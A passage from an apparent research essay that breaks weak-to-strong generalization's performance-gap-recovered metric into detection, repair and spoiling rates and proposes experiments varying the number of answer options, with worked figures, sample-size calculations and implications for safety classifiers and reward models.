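The student's answer differs from the supervisor's on 144 + 96 = 240 of the supervisor's 600 errors, so h = 0.40. The student is right on 144 of those 240, so r = 0.60. It is wrong on 70 of the 1,400 questions the supervisor answered correctly, so d = 0.05. Its accuracy is 1,474 / 2,000 = 0.737, and with a ceiling of 0.90 its PGR is 0.037 / 0.20 = 0.185.

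A much more cautious student could have the same PGR. If it changed the supervisor's answer on only 74 of the supervisor's errors, corrected all of them and kept every correct answer, it would also gain 74 questions. The table shows how the two students differ.

Measuring correction separately from detection matters more now that AI agents search for methods that raise PGR. Anthropic describes the main bottleneck in this kind of research as finding metrics that agents can reliably improve without overfitting. On two-answer tasks, r is always 1, so an agent can raise PGR only by increasing h or reducing d.

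It also helps to fill in the table for the student before it has seen any weak labels, because it may already be far better than its supervisor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests, to supervise Qwen3-14B. The student scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on randomly selected weak labels and 87.0% after training on true ones. Its PGR after training on weak labels is 0.97, but it would have had a PGR of 0.78 before any training. On free-form mathematics, a similar calculation for another pair of models gives 0.94 after training and 0.63 before.

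### What published averages leave open

On a two-answer task, w, s and raw agreement are enough to fill in the whole table. If A is raw agreement, the share of questions that both models get right is

(w + s + A − 1) / 2

With w = 0.70, s = 0.785 and A = 0.845, this is 0.665, or 1,330 questions out of 2,000. Subtraction gives the other three cells.

With more than two answers, the same three figures leave the detection rate uncertain, as in the earlier agreement example, and the repair rate even more so. The ten-option example has w = 0.70, s = 0.737 and A = 0.845. Very different students fit those figures:

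| | Lowest possible r | Student in the example | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, h | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Repair rate, r | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Spoiling rate, d | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* plots agreement separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. These two values give d and h directly and, combined with w and s, also give r.

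Publishing each model's answer to every question would be better still. Other researchers could then group the questions by difficulty, see which wrong answers are common and compare the student with the ceiling on the same errors. Goel and colleagues call for this, and their comparison of 130 models depended on per-question results released by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions in training. If a remedy leaves the model's performance too high on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the average error is zero even though the remedy hasn't restored the proper result on any question.

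### Repair above chance

A student that guesses after rejecting the supervisor's answer has a repair rate of 1/(K − 1). Subtracting this and rescaling gives

repair above chance = (r − 1/(K − 1)) / (1 − 1/(K − 1))

The result is 0 for a student that guesses and 1 for a student that corrects every error it notices. A repair rate of 0.60 becomes 0.20 with three options, 0.40 with four and 0.55 with ten. It stays at about 0.60 with free-form answers, because a guess almost never succeeds. For K = 2 the formula gives 0/0, so a two-answer test can't measure repair above chance, however many questions it has.

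The formula treats the remaining options as equally plausible, which can overstate the student's ability. The supervisor's answer is often the most plausible of the wrong options, so a student that rejects it may easily rule out the rest.

An experimenter could measure the baseline instead of assuming it, by removing the supervisor's wrong answer from the list and having a model choose among the rest without seeing the question. If that model were right 30% of the time, the student's 0.60 would become (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.43. The student can also be compared with the ceiling model. If the ceiling model answered 180 of the same 240 questions correctly, its rate would be 0.75, and the student's 0.60 would look fairly good.

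### How many questions the measurement needs

Only questions on which the supervisor is wrong and the student disagrees bear on r. With n test questions there are n(1 − w)h of them, and the standard error of r is

√[r(1 − r) / (n(1 − w)h)]

With w = 0.70 and h = 0.40, a 2,000-question test leaves 240 questions for estimating r. If the measured r is 0.60, the standard error is about 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.66. A 500-question test would leave only 60 questions and double the standard error. With w = 0.90, only 80 of the 2,000 questions would remain, so a test gives a more precise estimate of repair when the supervisor makes more errors on it.

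Comparing two formats takes more questions. If the two sets of results are independent, an experimenter would need about 3,200 questions in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between r = 0.50 and r = 0.60 at the usual 5% significance level. This figure accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, so the experimenter would also have to repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary between runs.

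If true answers are expensive, it makes sense to obtain them first for the questions on which student and supervisor disagree. The example has 310 such questions, and their true answers are enough to calculate both r and the student's gain of 74 questions. Calculating h and d also requires an estimate of w, which could come from a random sample of the remaining questions.

Unlabelled data cannot replace true answers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases with linear students where the supervisors' predictions, the students' predictions and all other unlabelled data are identical. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the student's mean squared error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other.

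### An experiment that changes only the number of answers

The clearest test would use one set of questions in four formats: two options, four options, ten options and free answers. For each format, the experimenter would train a student on weak labels and a ceiling model on true labels, using the same number of labels every time. Testing every model in all four formats would give 16 combinations of training and test format. The experimenter could then isolate the effect of scoring by comparing one student's results across test formats. Comparing students trained in different formats on the same test would isolate the effect of training.

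With fewer options, the supervisor guesses correctly more often, which changes both w and the errors the student learns from. One way to prevent this is to have the supervisor rate all ten options once. The two-option version would then keep the right answer and the wrong option the supervisor rated highest, and the four-option version would keep the right answer and the three highest-rated wrong ones. The supervisor's top-rated answer is then the same in every version. For free answers, the label would be the text of that option. This holds w and the supervisor's errors fixed, so the experiment would show whether h and d change with K. A second set of runs, in which the supervisor answers each format afresh, would show how much the change in its accuracy matters.

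Matching w alone would not be enough, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that equally accurate labels with different errors produced very different students. In a theoretical example from Li and Cai, the supervisors in two cases have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The error is higher when the student can represent, and therefore learn, the largest part of the supervisors' error.

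MMLU-Pro already contains suitable questions. Goel and colleagues identified 8,707 that a model can answer without seeing the options, and most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a weak-to-strong experiment that changes only K. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions, free-form mathematics and chess, but the subject changes along with the format. *MedZERO* (2026), which trains a medical model on questions that another model writes, compares sets with four, six and ten options. Each set has its own questions (601, 458 and 283, respectively), and the model being trained doesn't see the options. Average accuracy on four tests differed by only about half a point.

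### The closest published experiment

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, varied the number of options separately in training and testing, but they trained on true answers rather than a weak supervisor's labels. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and sampling wrong ones at random. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on 8,004 of the questions, and tested each trained model on the other 1,413 in all five formats. The table gives accuracy for three of the formats.

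| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 4 | Llama, 10 | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 4 | Qwen, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 67.8% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 64.2% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 69.8% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

In this table, each model did best on each test when its training questions had the same number of options. Changing only the test format therefore exaggerates the effect of K. The Llama model trained on two options lost 27.8 points when the test went from two options to ten. When the training format matched each test, the loss was 21.7 points, so about 6 of the 27.8 points came from the mismatch. A mismatch could also change PGR if the supervisor, student and ceiling adapt to a new format to different degrees.

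These results also help to choose between the earlier models of guessing. Llama scored 80.3% with two options. From that score, Luce's rule with equally tempting wrong options predicts 31% with ten options, while the assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random predicts 64%. With matched training, Llama scored 58.6%, much closer to the second prediction. Qwen scored 50.1%, compared with predictions of 28% and 60%. If supervisors, students and ceiling models all behave like this, PGR should fall less as K grows than Luce's rule implies, at least on MMLU-Pro, where many wrong options are easy to dismiss.

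Guo and colleagues also checked how often a model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged a sample of responses and people verified its judgments. The share fell from 24% with two options to under 10% with ten. In a two-option test, these answers count toward the model's score without good evidence that it could have worked them out.

A weak-to-strong version could reuse most of this design by replacing the true training answers with a supervisor's answers. At the rates in the worked example, about 170 of the 1,413 test questions would be usable for estimating r, giving the estimate a standard error near 0.04.

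### Choosing the wrong options

Wrong options that are easy to dismiss affect training as well as testing. Guo and colleagues reduced their training questions to two options in several ways, then tested on all ten. They had a model answer each question eight times and measured an option's strength by its share of the wrong answers. When they used each model's own answers to choose the strongest wrong option instead of the weakest, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.2% for Llama and from 39.9% to 47.0% for Qwen. Training on ten options instead of two random ones raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. If an experiment compared pairs containing a weak wrong option with sets of ten containing strong ones, the effect of option strength would be mistaken for part of the effect of K, the number of options.

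Picking pairs by the supervisor's ratings avoids some of this problem but makes the two-option questions unusually hard for the supervisor. Researchers usually pair the right answer with a random wrong one, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) does. A careful experiment could include both kinds of pairs.

A wrong option's similarity in spelling to the right answer is not a good substitute for its measured strength. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a study of pruning (removing some of a model's weights), replaced ordinary wrong options with those that shared the most three-letter sequences with the right answer. Before pruning, this change lowered accuracy only from 90.0% to 85.0%.

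Added options can also be right by accident. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 981 Turkish exam questions with their original five options, then with five more borrowed from other questions. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. With the added options, the model missed 115 questions it had answered correctly before, and it chose a borrowed option on 102 of them. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions flagged as asking for an exception or for what is not true, and by 5.9 points on the rest. On a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", a borrowed option can easily be a second right answer. A student that rejected the supervisor's error and chose that option would be counted as failing to correct it, so r would be too low.

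Wrong options written for the purpose need checking too. When Guo and colleagues had a model write new wrong options for 5,000 medical questions, 652 candidates over 35,000 rounds meant the same as the right answer, as with "thiamine" and "vitamin B1". They used a separate check to catch and replace these. With such checks, generated options can work well in training. Llama and Qwen wrote eight extra options for each two-option question, and training on the longer lists raised ten-option accuracy to 56.1% for Llama and 50.7% for Qwen. This recovered over half of the accuracy Llama had lost from training on two options and all of the accuracy Qwen had lost.

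### Matching free answers

A free-answer version needs questions that make sense without their answer options. Guo and colleagues filtered out questions worded "which of the following" and those that require choosing the best of several descriptions. The controlled experiment should drop such questions from all four formats, so that the free-answer version covers the same mix of topics as the others.

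The grader must compare each student answer with both the true answer and the supervisor's. If it misses a match with either one, it puts the answer in the cell for different wrong answers. Suppose the grader misses 5% of matches on the 600 questions that the supervisor got wrong. About 18 of the 360 repeated errors and 7 of the 144 corrections would move to that cell. The student would seem to reject more errors than it did (h = 0.43 instead of 0.40) and to correct a smaller share of those it rejected (r = 0.53 instead of 0.60). The grader therefore needs a list of equivalent forms, such as "25", "twenty-five" and "25 roommates", and people should check a sample of the answers it marks as different wrong answers.

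Removing the options also affects some models more than others. On the news questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, accuracy was about 11 points lower without options for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 points lower for GPT-4o-mini. If a supervisor lost twice as many points as its student and ceiling, the gap between supervisor and ceiling would widen, and PGR would change even if the student had learned the same things.

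An intermediate format could help to explain such losses. *The Benchmark Illusion* tested models on choosing an option, writing an answer with the candidates in view, and writing one without them. Pruning removed 0.05, 0.10 and 0.21 of the accuracy the models could have lost in these formats, respectively. A weak-to-strong student might likewise correct more errors when it writes answers with the candidates in view than without them, which would suggest that it could recognise some right answers it couldn't produce.

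### When the job is a yes/no verdict

Two-answer scoring is still appropriate for a job that has two answers. A safety classifier, for example, decides whether a request or a piece of code is dangerous. If the supervisor labels a dangerous program safe and the student labels it dangerous, the student has done everything the job requires. The repair rate is 1 because the job itself has only two answers, so it is not an artefact of the test. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says its methods might eventually produce safety classifiers and reward models, which score a model's outputs for use in training.

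For a classifier, it also helps to know how h and d differ between dangerous and harmless requests. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and a student classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 harmless ones, so only one flag in twelve is right. PGR on a balanced test would not reveal this. A separate table for each kind of request would show whether the student had learned to catch dangerous requests the supervisor missed or to avoid flagging harmless ones.

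The defence is weaker for reward models. Burns and colleagues tested their reward models on choices between two replies and left out the later step, in which developers train a chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. That chatbot can produce any number of replies, and the reward model has to rank the best above the rest. A student that rejects a bad reply in favour of the only alternative may still fail to find the best of ten, so a test for this use should include sets of ten replies as well as pairs.

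Even for a yes/no task, experimenters should record the student's probabilities along with its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much rewording a prompt changes an AI judge's decisions, points out that a "yes" that becomes less confident still counts as perfectly consistent, while the same drift on a five-point scale can register as a change. If a student's probability of danger rises from 0.05 to 0.45 on a program that its supervisor wrongly labelled safe, its verdict stays the same, but a developer who flags programs at 0.30 or above would now catch it.
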